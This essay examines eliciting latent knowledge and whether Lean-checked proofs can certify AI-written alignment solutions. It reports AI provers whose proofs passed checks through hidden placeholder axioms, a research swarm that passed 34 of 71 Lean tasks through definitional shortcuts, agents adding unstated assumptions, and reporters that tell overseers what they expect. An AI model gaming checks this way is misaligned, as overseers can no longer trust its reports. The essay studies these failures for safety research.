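# Machine-checked proofs and AI-written solutions to eliciting latent knowledge

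## The problem, and why a proof checker seems to help

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about a situation, including facts that its human overseers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on getting AI systems to act as people intend, posed the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) goes through a series of candidate solutions and finds that none works in every case. The report is still fairly hopeful, and one possibility it discusses is that AI systems will eventually do some of this research themselves.

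ELK is a problem because people cannot always check what an AI system reports, and they would also have to check an AI-written solution to ELK. One proposal is to accept such a solution only if it comes with a mathematical proof that a computer has verified. How much this would help depends on exactly what the problem is and what counts as solving it.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the building's many sensors and actuators, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their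 judgements. The system then searches for action sequences whose predicted footage this second model would rate highly.

The problem is that plans are scored on their predicted footage. Some action sequences keep thieves out. Others let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or interfere with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predicted footage looks just as good. A person reading a long list of actuator commands cannot tell which kind of plan it is. The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, but it may stop working once the plans get sophisticated enough. They also dislike a situation in which the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

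The predictor does get the footage right, though. If the camera will show a diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera, the tampering must figure somewhere in the computation behind the prediction. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would let people reject plans that lead to such tampering without understanding how it worked.

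To get such answers, ARC adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. The obvious approach is to first let the vault be run by a weak AI whose plans people can follow and whose attempts at tampering anyone can spot. Engineers would train the reporter on people's answers about those episodes and hope that it stays honest when a much stronger system runs the vault.

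Two quite different reporters would score perfectly in that training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows marking which depend on which, that gives the probability of each variable's possible values given what has been observed. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

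The direct translator starts from the predictor's finished picture of the room. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, works out which of the human's values that position falls under, and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

People could see what was happening in every training episode, so the two reporters give the same answers there and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. (If the people labelling the episodes make even one mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.) The reporters disagree when the stronger system finds a plan that fools people. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal. With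 the human simulator, the search for plans again rewards whatever fools the owner. Christiano and colleagues could not say which reporter training would produce, and for their purposes that was enough to reject the approach.

### Builder and breaker

ARC works on the problem through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which the strategy might go wrong, specifying how the predictor works and how people reason there. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may then object that the scenario is inconsistent or that the strategy would produce the good reporter after all. If the objection holds, the breaker has to look for another scenario; otherwise, the builder has to look for another strategy.

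The two reporters above come from one round of this game. In a later round, the builder tries to get better data by having a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage herself. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, the operator might build her plan around flaw number 9, while a watcher thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this watcher now gets the answer wrong and loses marks, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a watcher who checks for all hundred flaws. It gets full marks, because a human could recognise any plan the operator can devise, but it still fails on a plan that no human could understand.

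Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. The predictor has already located the diamond, so translating its result should be simpler than simulating a human. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, gives ARC's reply that the predictor might represent the world as individual atoms. Translating atoms into "the diamond" could then require a more complicated reporter than simulating a person would, and the penalty would select the human simulator. ARC conceded that the atoms example is not very realistic, but suspected that other mismatches between a model's concepts and human ones could have the same effect.

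That concession does not help the builder, because the breaker only has to describe something possible. ARC wants a worst-case solution, a training method that works for every way the predictor could plausibly think. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is logically consistent and physically possible, so ARC rejects any strategy that fails for it, however improbable such a predictor may be. Readers may reasonably find this standard excessive. Christiano and colleagues defend it by arguing that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. They also find it convenient, because they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

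The game succeeds when it produces a strategy for which the researchers can think of no counterexample "despite trying hard". They meant such a strategy to be ready for practical testing, and they compared the game's role in their work to that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. But a failed search for counterexamples is weaker than a proof, because the searchers may have missed one. The researchers also had no formal definition of what it is for a model to know something. Until someone solves the problem, they wrote, the "ultimate arbiter" is human judgement. Relying on judgement hardly mattered for the strategies they had looked at, because the failures were blatant. The predictor models the theft in detail, and the reporter's answer is that it did not happen. Relying on judgement would matter much more for a strategy proposed as the solution.

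Experiments cannot replace the judges here, because the claim covers predictors that nobody has built, including ones much more capable than any that exist. Experiments could refute the claim by producing a single dishonest reporter, but they could not establish it, however many honest reporters they produced.

### Handing the problem to AI systems

Part of the case for giving this work to AI is that AI can increasingly do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has, by its own measurements, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People set the priorities and had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, September 2026) describes groups of off-the-shelf agents that were given a scope but no scientific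 ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced so many theoretical notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect to need at least several months to review them.

The other argument for using AI systems to do this research is that they work quickly. If AI systems become too capable for people to oversee with present methods, better methods will be needed soon. The 2021 report described the hope that weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise piece by piece, might solve alignment before stronger ones arrive. OpenAI now gives a version of this argument as one of its reasons for automating research.

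Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a bad fit for the kind of research that agents do best, because there is no test set of things that a model knows and people cannot find out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults with public benchmarks, such as deception and sycophancy, and the agents improved the scores for all ten. The paper gives ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

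*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains what goes wrong in such cases. Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts can verify success and agree on it. One of the paper's examples is proving a mathematical result. Other tasks are fuzzy, and people make systematic errors in judging some of them. If developers train an AI researcher on the approval of human reviewers, its remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI isn't sabotaging anything. The mistakes may also be unlike human ones, or occur in arguments that depend on concepts no reviewer can follow.

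Suppose an AI system submits a training strategy for ELK with a long argument that no counterexample exists, and the reviewers find no hole in it. The argument may be correct, or it may be wrong in a way they cannot see. The SmartVault raises much the same problem. Where reviewers are reliable, training on approval gives the same reward to a system that produces correct arguments and to one that produces arguments that look correct to reviewers. The two systems behave differently only where reviewers are unreliable. Using another AI system as the breaker would help somewhat, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents that share weights and training data tend to produce correlated work, so such a breaker may miss what the builder missed.

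Testing the strategy on present models does not settle the question either. According to Bowkis and colleagues, researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, where they can still tell whether the method worked. For ELK, those are the cases where a human simulator and a direct translator are hardest to tell apart.

### What a proof would add

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exactly defined language, in which every statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking one takes care but no insight, so a computer can do it, using a program called a proof assistant. The proof assistant that comes up most often in this connection is Lean. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as Lean code, and a small trusted part of the program, the kernel, does the final checking. Gusev and Bernal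 Neira explain that the reader then has to trust only the checker, not the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof.

This suggests a rule for AI-written work on ELK: accept a solution only with a machine-checked proof that it works. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends the same division of labour for complex arguments in general, with the verifier checking the answer and the human checking the question. A persuasive but invalid argument can get past a tired reviewer but not past a sound proof checker, whether or not its author was honest, or even human. A theorem can also cover every predictor of a certain kind, including those that nobody has built, which is the form a worst-case claim takes. A machine-checked proof would replace the most doubtful step in the builder and breaker game, where the experts stop finding counterexamples and declare the strategy sound.

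ARC did not ask for machine-checked proofs in 2021. Christiano and colleagues held that anyone should be able to make their strategies and counterexamples more precise on demand, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal, expecting that it could be formalised. Astral Codex Ten took ARC to be aiming for a solution that could fail only under a long list of pessimistic assumptions, and thought ARC might never get a literal proof of any solution. ARC later turned to heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and open to revision.

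Still, suppose that an AI system produces what the rule requires and Lean accepts the proof. The theorem would have to state roughly that, for every predictor that meets certain conditions, the proposed training method produces a reporter that never gives an answer the predictor knows to be worse than another. Whoever has to decide whether to rely on the proof still has four questions to answer.

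1. Is the proof valid? This is the question that the proof checker exists to answer.
2. Does the formal statement say what its author meant? Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a definition in the code may differ from the intended one, or that a theorem's conditions may be impossible to meet, in which case the theorem is true and says nothing. A theorem about predictors that cannot exist would pass the checker without trouble.
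3. Are the definitions of knowing and honesty the right ones? An author might define an honest reporter as one that agrees with people whenever people can see what happened, and might write that into Lean without a slip. The human simulator would count as honest.
4. Do the theorem's assumptions hold of the trained model? A proof about predictors that reason with a Bayes net applies to a real neural network only if the network reasons in that way, and Christiano and colleagues themselves expected real models to be a good deal messier.

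## What a proof checker certifies, and what it leaves open

A proof assistant checks that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem it proves is the one the author intended.

### From a statement to a checked proof

To state in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author who starts from scratch must first define "even", for instance by calling a whole number n even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The claim is then that for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. Lean translates this text into an explicit form in which every symbol has one exact meaning. It uses fixed rules to fill in anything the author left open, such as what kind of number a "3" is.

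Almost everyone writes a formal proof using tactics, which are commands such as "unfold this definition", "use that lemma" or "finish by algebra", rather than writing it out in full. Here the tactics would take the k that makes a even and the m that makes b even, give k + m as the number that makes a + b even, and call an algebra routine to confirm that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m). Some tactics are large programs that search a whole library of lemmas. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because they only build a proof term, a single expression that records every step of the argument.

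Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. Lean's kernel checks a proof by working out the type of the proof term and comparing it with the statement, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does so. If the two match, Lean stores the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

Proofs in Lean start from the built-in rules of its logic and, usually, three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if they imply each other. The second makes equivalent objects equal once a mathematician has grouped them into classes. The third lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection.

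Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026) made this list part of the acceptance criteria for a large project that an AI system wrote under his direction. The project passes if it compiles, its main theorems depend on no placeholders, and Lean lists the three standard axioms and no others for each of those theorems.

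### What a reader still has to trust

Someone who relies on a theorem because Lean accepted it is relying on several things at once.

- The kernel must be correct. This is the smallest worry, since the kernel is short enough for people to audit, and a cautious user can run the proof term through a second checker that somebody else wrote.
- The axioms must be acceptable. Lean lets an author declare any axiom, including the theorem itself under another name. Miller describes such an axiom as a placeholder "renamed to look principled".
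- The build environment must be sound. It includes the version of Lean, the version of Mathlib (the large shared library of Lean mathematics) and whatever script reports that the proof has passed. A script that looks only at whether the file compiled can miss things that Lean itself has recorded.
- The definitions and the statement must mean what the reader thinks they mean. Suppose that the author had called n even if n = k + m for some whole numbers k and m. Every number would then be even. The theorem would still pass, with an easier proof, and it would still have the word "even" in it.

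Engineers can check the kernel, the axioms and the environment by rebuilding the project on a clean machine and auditing the result. Rebuilding does not catch a bad definition. The kernel accepts the second definition of "even" just as it accepts the usual one, because a definition only introduces a name and cannot be invalid in the way that a proof can.

### Placeholders that assume the result

Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for proofs that an author plans to supply later. Lean accepts the claim with a warning, so work can continue elsewhere in the project. It implements the placeholder as an axiom that can prove any statement. A common test for AI-written proofs is therefore that the file compiles and a scan finds no "sorry".

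*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) shows that this test is too weak. The paper presents a search method that spreads a fixed number of proof attempts over several lines of attack and takes part of its reward from whether Lean accepts them. Bodla and Yang ran it with three prover models on four sets of problems and had Lean list the axioms used by every proof that compiled. On PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems at the level of a hard university competition, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve 44 with 128 attempts at each problem, but 19 of those proofs depended on the placeholder's axiom.

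The model's developers had already described how this can happen. One of Lean's tactics looks through the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. Under certain conditions, it can leave the goal unproved without leaving a "sorry" where the scan would find it. The audit also affected proofs that the model had produced by plain sampling, without any search:

| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
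|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

These numbers come from one fairly small model on one set of problems, so they are not a general rate of cheating. The audit found no such proofs from the other two models, and Bodla and Yang decline to attribute the higher counts to the search method. But the bad proofs were numerous enough to reverse a ranking. With search and 128 attempts, the DeepSeek model appeared to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which solved 36 problems, though it was clearly worse after the audit. The search had also rewarded the bad proofs throughout, because its reward came from the weaker test.

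Fixing this takes little effort. One command prints the axioms a proof depends on, and a rule that accepts AI-written proofs only when that list is clean would have stopped all 19. Bodla and Yang point out that the list shows only which axioms were used, not whether the theorem is the intended one.

### Shortcuts that leave the axiom list clean

An author who wants an easy proof can also change what has to be proved. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, describes a swarm of research agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in that swarm, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a proof of the intended claim. The axiom list does not expose such a shortcut, because the proof is valid for the definition as written and uses no forbidden axiom. If the definition of "even"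 covered every number, for example, a proof that any number is even would be valid. Nearly half the tasks is a large share for a check often thought impossible to fool, though one swarm cannot show how common the problem is.

An author can also hide the difficulty in a theorem's conditions. A theorem has the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows", and the axiom list doesn't include the conditions or show how much they assume. In Miller's project, the theorem on the behaviour of very many particles takes a stability estimate as a condition. This is harmless because the project declares the condition openly and proves the estimate separately. A less scrupulous author could take as a condition the one fact that nobody knows how to prove, and the file would still compile with a clean axiom list.

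A definition can also unintentionally leave a theorem without content, as happened earlier in Miller's project. Miller, a mathematician, directed Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for about a month while it formalised a known result in kinetic theory, the study of how large numbers of particles move. The result concerns the Vlasov equation, which describes the average behaviour of many particles that attract or repel one another. The project grew to 299 declarations, the named definitions and theorems that make up a Lean file.

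The problem was in the definition of a solution. Mathematicians often look for weak solutions, which satisfy an equation like this one on average rather than at every point. They multiply the equation by a test function, a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region, and require the averaged equation to hold for every test function. The more test functions there are, the stricter the definition.

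The Lean definition described the test functions with a symbol that once meant "infinitely differentiable". In the project's version of Mathlib, it meant "analytic", a stricter property. An analytic function that is zero on any open region is zero everywhere. Test functions must also be zero outside a bounded region, so the only one left was the constant zero function. This reduced the averaged equation to 0 = 0. Anything then counted as a weak solution, so a theorem that a particular candidate was a weak solution was trivially true.

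Lean kept accepting the whole project. Miller caught the error by reading the definition and running a command that shows how Lean interprets an expression, which took thirty seconds. The fix required changes in twelve places. Miller describes the error as "ours" and does not suggest the agent was looking for a shortcut. This makes the case more worrying in one respect, because a reviewer watching for signs of cheating would have found none.

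### When the proof is honest and the statement is wrong

Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement means what its author intended. It can fail even when every part of the checking works and nobody has taken a shortcut.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example. Someone asks an AI system to formalise the fact that 3/2 = 1.5, and the system does not specify what kind of numbers these are. Lean treats them as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) by default. Lean's division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 3/2 is 1. The system ends up with the statement 3/2 = 1, which is true for natural numbers, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of it. For fractions, the statement would be false and no proof could exist.

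Whole-number division rounds down, so it turns 1/2 into 0. It is written with the same symbol as ordinary division, and a hurried reader would probably mistake one for the other. In a theorem that bounds the probability of a failure, this kind of slip could replace the intended bound with a completely different one.

Yanahama and Sannai list other common mismatches. A statement may lack an assumption or include an extra one. It may put "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order, which turns the intended "every lock has its own key" into "one key opens every lock." The AI system may also rephrase the problem and prove a similar but different statement.

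Problem sets built to test provers contain many such errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from running automatic checkers on five widely used Lean benchmarks. For 398 of them, a machine could certify the defect, for instance by producing a counterexample to a supposed theorem or by showing that a theorem's conditions can never hold. The remaining findings are less certain. The defects raised scores when provers got credit for empty theorems and lowered them when provers failed to prove false ones.

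AI systems seem to do better at formalising whole research papers. In *PAPER2LEAN*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents formalise 20 papers in mathematical optimisation. One agent wrote each formal statement, another compared it with the paper, and a third repaired it if the two differed. All 20 projects compiled without placeholders. Four experts then compared the statements with the papers, with two experts checking each paper, and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The 21 unfaithful items were spread over seven papers, and the worst of these papers had 6 unfaithful items out of 24.

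An error rate of 4% is low for a first draft, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs one particular theorem to be right, because about a third of the papers had at least one faulty statement and Lean had accepted all the faulty statements. A system that writes both the statement and the proof can also make a hard proof easier by changing the statement. If the agents failed repeatedly to prove something, and the planning agent concluded that assumptions were missing, the system was allowed to add them. Sometimes this was correct, because the paper had made the assumption elsewhere. In other cases the added assumption was not in the paper, and Bai and colleagues describe one in which the system had assumed key facts from the proof that it was supposed to derive.

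### How well AI systems can compare statements

If AI systems write too many formal statements for people to compare with their sources, other AI systems might do the comparing. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it, using 197 inputs from 18 real Lean projects on subjects from number theory to cryptography. Qiu and colleagues searched the projects' histories for changes to statements or definitions, and recovered the versions before and after each change where both existed. They then matched each version with a claim from an independent source, such as a research paper.

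Each tested model gets the informal claim, the formal statement and the definitions that statement depends on. The test omits the proofs because they don't affect what the statement means. The model must decide whether the formal version preserves the content of the claim. A strictly stronger or weaker version counts as a mismatch. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied the reference labels, and a human annotator decided the cases where it was unsure. The labels mark 87 inputs as aligned and 110 as misaligned.

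One of the misaligned inputs is a theorem about a sequence of random steps, such as a gambler's winnings in successive rounds. In the source, the game is assumed to be fair, so the expected winnings in the next round are always zero. An indexing error in the formal version added the assumption that the gambler knows each round's winnings before it is played. Winnings that are already known must equal their expected value, so the formal theorem covered only the case where the winnings are zero in every round. Someone on the project later noticed the error and fixed it, and Qiu and colleagues found the case through the word "vacuity" in the title of the fix.

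Missing or altered conditions were the most common type of mismatch, with 48 cases, followed by wrong formulas or bounds, with 30. A single input could have several faults, and people had not yet confirmed this classification.

Qiu and colleagues tested six models with two sets of instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol did best with the short instructions. It answered correctly for 82.7% of the inputs, compared with 56% for answering "misaligned" every time, and missed about a fifth of the real mismatches. With more structured instructions, the same model missed only 7%, but 28% of the mismatches it reported were false, up from 12% with the short instructions.

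The second setting is probably better for a rule that accepts only faithful theorems, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed mismatch could lead to trusting an empty theorem. But a correct verdict did not always come with a correct reason. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected 101 misaligned inputs under the structured instruction, and its reason was consistent with the reference explanation in 92 of them. In one of the others, it rejected a statement from cryptography but dismissed the actual fault with a false claim about algebra.

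The scores may overstate how well the models perform, because an OpenAI model supplied most of the labels and an OpenAI model came first. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, some of their agreement is shared error. The benchmark is also weak evidence of how often formalisations go wrong in general, because Qiu and colleagues looked for examples where something had needed fixing.

### How much a person has to read

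People could do the comparison themselves if there were less to compare. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, but its definitions may rest on others, spread over many files. Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Atlas to find the definitions that matter for the comparison.

The tool draws a graph of everything in a project, with an arrow from each item to the items it uses, and notes where each use occurs. A definition affects what a theorem means if it occurs in the theorem's statement, but not if it occurs only in the proof, because the kernel has already checked that the proof establishes the statement. So the tool drops every arrow that comes from inside a theorem's proof. It keeps every arrow that comes from a definition, including from its body, since the body determines what the defined word means. It then starts at the theorem the reader cares about, follows the remaining arrows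 and lists whatever it reaches, along with any axioms the project declares.

The tool cut the list from 227 items to 14 for the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion (the random movement of a particle in a fluid). It cut the list from 1,963 items to 5 for a classical theorem on Fourier series by the mathematician Lennart Carleson. Across three projects that consisted mostly of proofs, the average reduction was between 94% and 99%. The average was only 27% in a project on the security of a digital signature scheme, where most of the work is defining the scheme and what it means to break it. For one theorem in that project, the tool removed only one of nine items.

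These percentages count items, and Yanahama and Sannai did not measure whether reviewers saved time. The tool also takes Lean's standard library and Mathlib as given, which matters for mistakes like the one in Miller's project. The definition of a weak solution would have been on the reviewer's list, but the symbol whose meaning had changed came from Mathlib, so the reviewer would still have had to know or look up its new meaning.

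A theorem about ELK would probably resemble the signature scheme more than the theorem on Fourier series. It would need definitions of a predictor, a reporter, a training method, a question, an honest answer and what it means for the predictor to know something, and the theorem's meaning would depend on every one of them.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

The largest current test of this way of working is OpenAI's publication of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many came with Lean proofs, but others did not. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Those manuscripts need ordinary line-by-line refereeing.

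Someone still has to compare the formalised statements with those in the manuscripts. Qiu and colleagues point to a manuscript about a geometric object called a hyperbolic group. Its result requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape made by joining triangles along their edges), but the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes on what the formalisation covers, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know about it. The LeanReviewBench scores do not cover this release, because Qiu and colleagues excluded several OpenAI and Anthropic projects that lacked a traceable history.

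In an outside study, *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library against a single version of Mathlib, measured the proof terms, and found the proofs bulky. In 40% of them, the intermediate claims made the proof longer than it would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, compared with 73% for Mathlib.

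Aryal's measurements suggest that people will learn less from reading these proofs than from reading human ones. None of this makes the proofs wrong, and the measurements do not concern whether the statements match the manuscripts. A mathematician who works through a proof sometimes notices that the theorem is odd, for example because an assumption is never used or the argument is suspiciously easy. If nobody reads the proof, any error in the formal statement has to be found by comparing it with the manuscript.

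That comparison can take much longer than the formalisation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that formalising and checking the argument in Lean took 17 hours. More than two weeks after the announcement, independent mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to establish that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. The first two follow-up papers relied on the construction without checking it.

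### An agreed statement to compare with

All of these reviewers could compare the formal statement with something outside the Lean file. The experts who reviewed the 20 optimisation papers had the papers themselves. Miller could see that the class of test functions was wrong because the term has a standard textbook definition. Anyone checking the Navier–Stokes theorem can compare it with a description of the problem published more than twenty years ago. People may disagree for a while over whether the formal and informal versions match, but they agree on what the informal version is.

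The most important terms in an ELK theorem, such as "knows", would have no accepted definitions against which to check the formal ones. A reviewer could still catch some failures, such as a theorem about honesty that is true but empty because no predictor meets its conditions. But even if the formal definition of "knows" is not empty, contains no slip and matches exactly what its author meant, the reviewer would still have to decide whether it is the right definition of what a model knows.

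## Writing an ELK solution as a theorem

Before anyone can prove that a training method solves ELK, someone has to write down the theorem. It might look like this:

> For every predictor M in the class G, the training method T produces a reporter R such that
>
> (1) cost(M with R) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost(M), and
>
> (2) R(x, q) = K(M, x, q) for every situation x in S and every question q in Q.

In words, for any predictor of a certain kind, the training method adds a reporter and increases the compute needed to train and run the system by at most a small fraction. For every situation and question the theorem covers, the reporter gives the answer that is correct according to the predictor's latent knowledge.

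| Symbol | What it stands for | Does it have an accepted definition? |
|---|---|---|
| M | The predictor | Yes. A trained neural network is a function with a long list of numerical settings. |
| G | The predictors that the theorem covers | The author can describe a class exactly but has to choose one. |
| T | The training method | Only in part. The algorithm has an exact definition, but the people who label its training data do not. |
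| cost, ε | Computation, and how much extra is acceptable | Yes. Computer scientists count operations, and the author picks a limit. |
| x, S | The situations | Yes, if a situation is just the data that the predictor receives. |
| q, Q | The questions | Only in part. A question is a string of text, but what it is about has no formal definition. |
| R(x, q) | The reporter's answer | Yes. It is the output of a program. |
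| K(M, x, q) | The answer that the predictor knows to be right | No. |

Most of this is ordinary mathematics, and the main difficulty is K. The people in T are a smaller difficulty, because the theorem has to assume something about how they answer questions, but ARC's test cases always include such an assumption too.

An appendix to ARC's report states the problem in a similar form. Christiano and colleagues start with an ordinary model, defined by an architecture, a loss and an algorithm that minimises the loss. A solution supplies a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a training procedure that uses about as much computation as the original. The new model must run about as fast as the original and do about as well at the original task when it isn't asked any questions. When it is asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than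 another.

ARC's condition is sensibly weaker than the candidate theorem, because it rules out an answer only if the model knows a better one. Condition (2) requires K to have a value for every question, even one about which the predictor has no belief.

The candidate theorem leaves the predictor unchanged, so it omits ARC's requirement about the original task. A theorem about a method that also retrains the predictor would need to include that requirement. Otherwise, a method that erased everything the predictor had learned would count as a solution, because a model that knows nothing cannot knowingly give a worse answer.

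Without the limit on extra computation, a builder could propose that people and AI assistants do science until they understand everything the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues reject this because it could take far more computation than training the predictor did. Ideally, they want the extra computation to grow more slowly than the predictor's own computation, which is stricter than limiting it to the fixed fraction ε.

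ARC could leave the meaning of "knows" to human judgement until someone solved the problem, but if only proofs are accepted, the word needs a formal definition before any solution can be checked. An AI system that submitted a proof would probably have to submit its own definition of K with it.

### A toy vault

An invented example, with a vault much simpler than ARC's, shows how much depends on K. Three statements can be true or false: the diamond is present (D), someone has tampered with the camera (C), and the picture shows a diamond (P). The picture shows a diamond if the diamond is present or someone has tampered with the camera. Otherwise it shows an empty pedestal.

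The predictor always computes D and C correctly from the planned actions. People see only the picture, and the question is always "Is the diamond present?" The direct translator answers with the predictor's value of D. The human simulator answers with P, because a person would base their answer on it. Nobody tampers with the camera in the training set.

| Diamond present (D) | Camera tampered with (C) | Picture shows (P) | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
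|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, the covert theft.

Suppose an AI system submits a proof that its reporter agrees with the human labels on the whole training set. If the reporter is the human simulator, the proof is immediate, because the label and the answer are both P. If it is the direct translator, it answers D, which matches the label because nobody tampers with the camera in training and so P equals D there. Lean could check either proof by going through the cases. Both proofs are valid, but they are useless to the diamond's owner, because the theorem is true of the human simulator she fears as well as the direct translator she wants.

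To separate the direct translator from the human simulator, the theorem has to cover the covert theft. This is easy in the toy vault, where the author can require that R equal D in all four cases. The direct translator then passes, and no proof exists for the human simulator. But this works only because the example comes with a table that lists D and a predictor that has a variable for it. For a trained network, the author would have to say which part of the computation represents the diamond, if any part does.

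The toy predictor is also never wrong, so the author doesn't have to choose between the truth about the diamond and the predictor's view of it. ELK is about the predictor's view, so if a thief fools the predictor too, an honest reporter will repeat its mistake.

### A theorem that is true and empty

Even if an author defines "knows", the definition can make the theorem vacuous. Suppose a reporter counts as honest if it answers a whenever the predictor knows that the answer is a, and the predictor "knows" something if it assigns it a probability of exactly 1. This definition looks strict, which may seem good in a safety theorem.

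Neural networks usually compute their probabilities with a formula that turns each score into a positive number and divides it by the total. With at least two possible answers, every probability is then strictly between 0 and 1. A computer may round one of them up to 1, but a theorem about exact real numbers ignores rounding. So by this definition no such predictor ever knows anything, and every reporter is honest, including one that answers "yes" to every question. The proof would be a few lines long, and its axiom list would show nothing wrong.

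Miller's project contained a definition that everything satisfied. Here nothing satisfies the definition, and the theorem is just as empty.

A fairly easy defence is for the reviewer to ask for two extra proofs, one that some predictor in the class knows something, and one that the human simulator fails the definition in the covert theft. The definition with a probability of 1 would fail both tests, but it could pass them if the author lowered the threshold to 99%.

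These tests catch a definition of "knows" that never applies to any predictor, but they can't rule out one that fails to apply to the predictors that matter. For instance, the definition might apply to the toy predictor but not to any predictor that represents the world as atoms. In general, a stricter definition of "knows" means that fewer reporters count as dishonest, which makes the theorem easier to prove.

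This also makes it risky to take a definition of knowledge from ARC's report. Christiano and colleagues list several signs that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer. They use the list to argue that a strategy fails, and they say a model might know something without showing every sign. If the list were used as a definition, a predictor that lacked even one sign would count as ignorant, and its reporter could give any answer.

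### Translating between Bayes nets

Even with a good definition of knowing, the author would still have to define an honest report of that knowledge, because the predictor's knowledge is about its own variables and the question is about the person's variables.

ARC's test case simplifies this by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as given, then computes how probable the values of its other variables are, including the footage to come. The person does the same in her own net, except that she has also seen the predicted footage. She answers a question by looking at the relevant variables in her net.

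An honest report would fill in the person's variables from the predictor's. For each variable h in her net, a function would take the state of the predictor's net and return a value for h. In the toy vault, the function for D copies the predictor's D. If these functions exist, K can be defined by applying them and then answering from the person's variables as she would.

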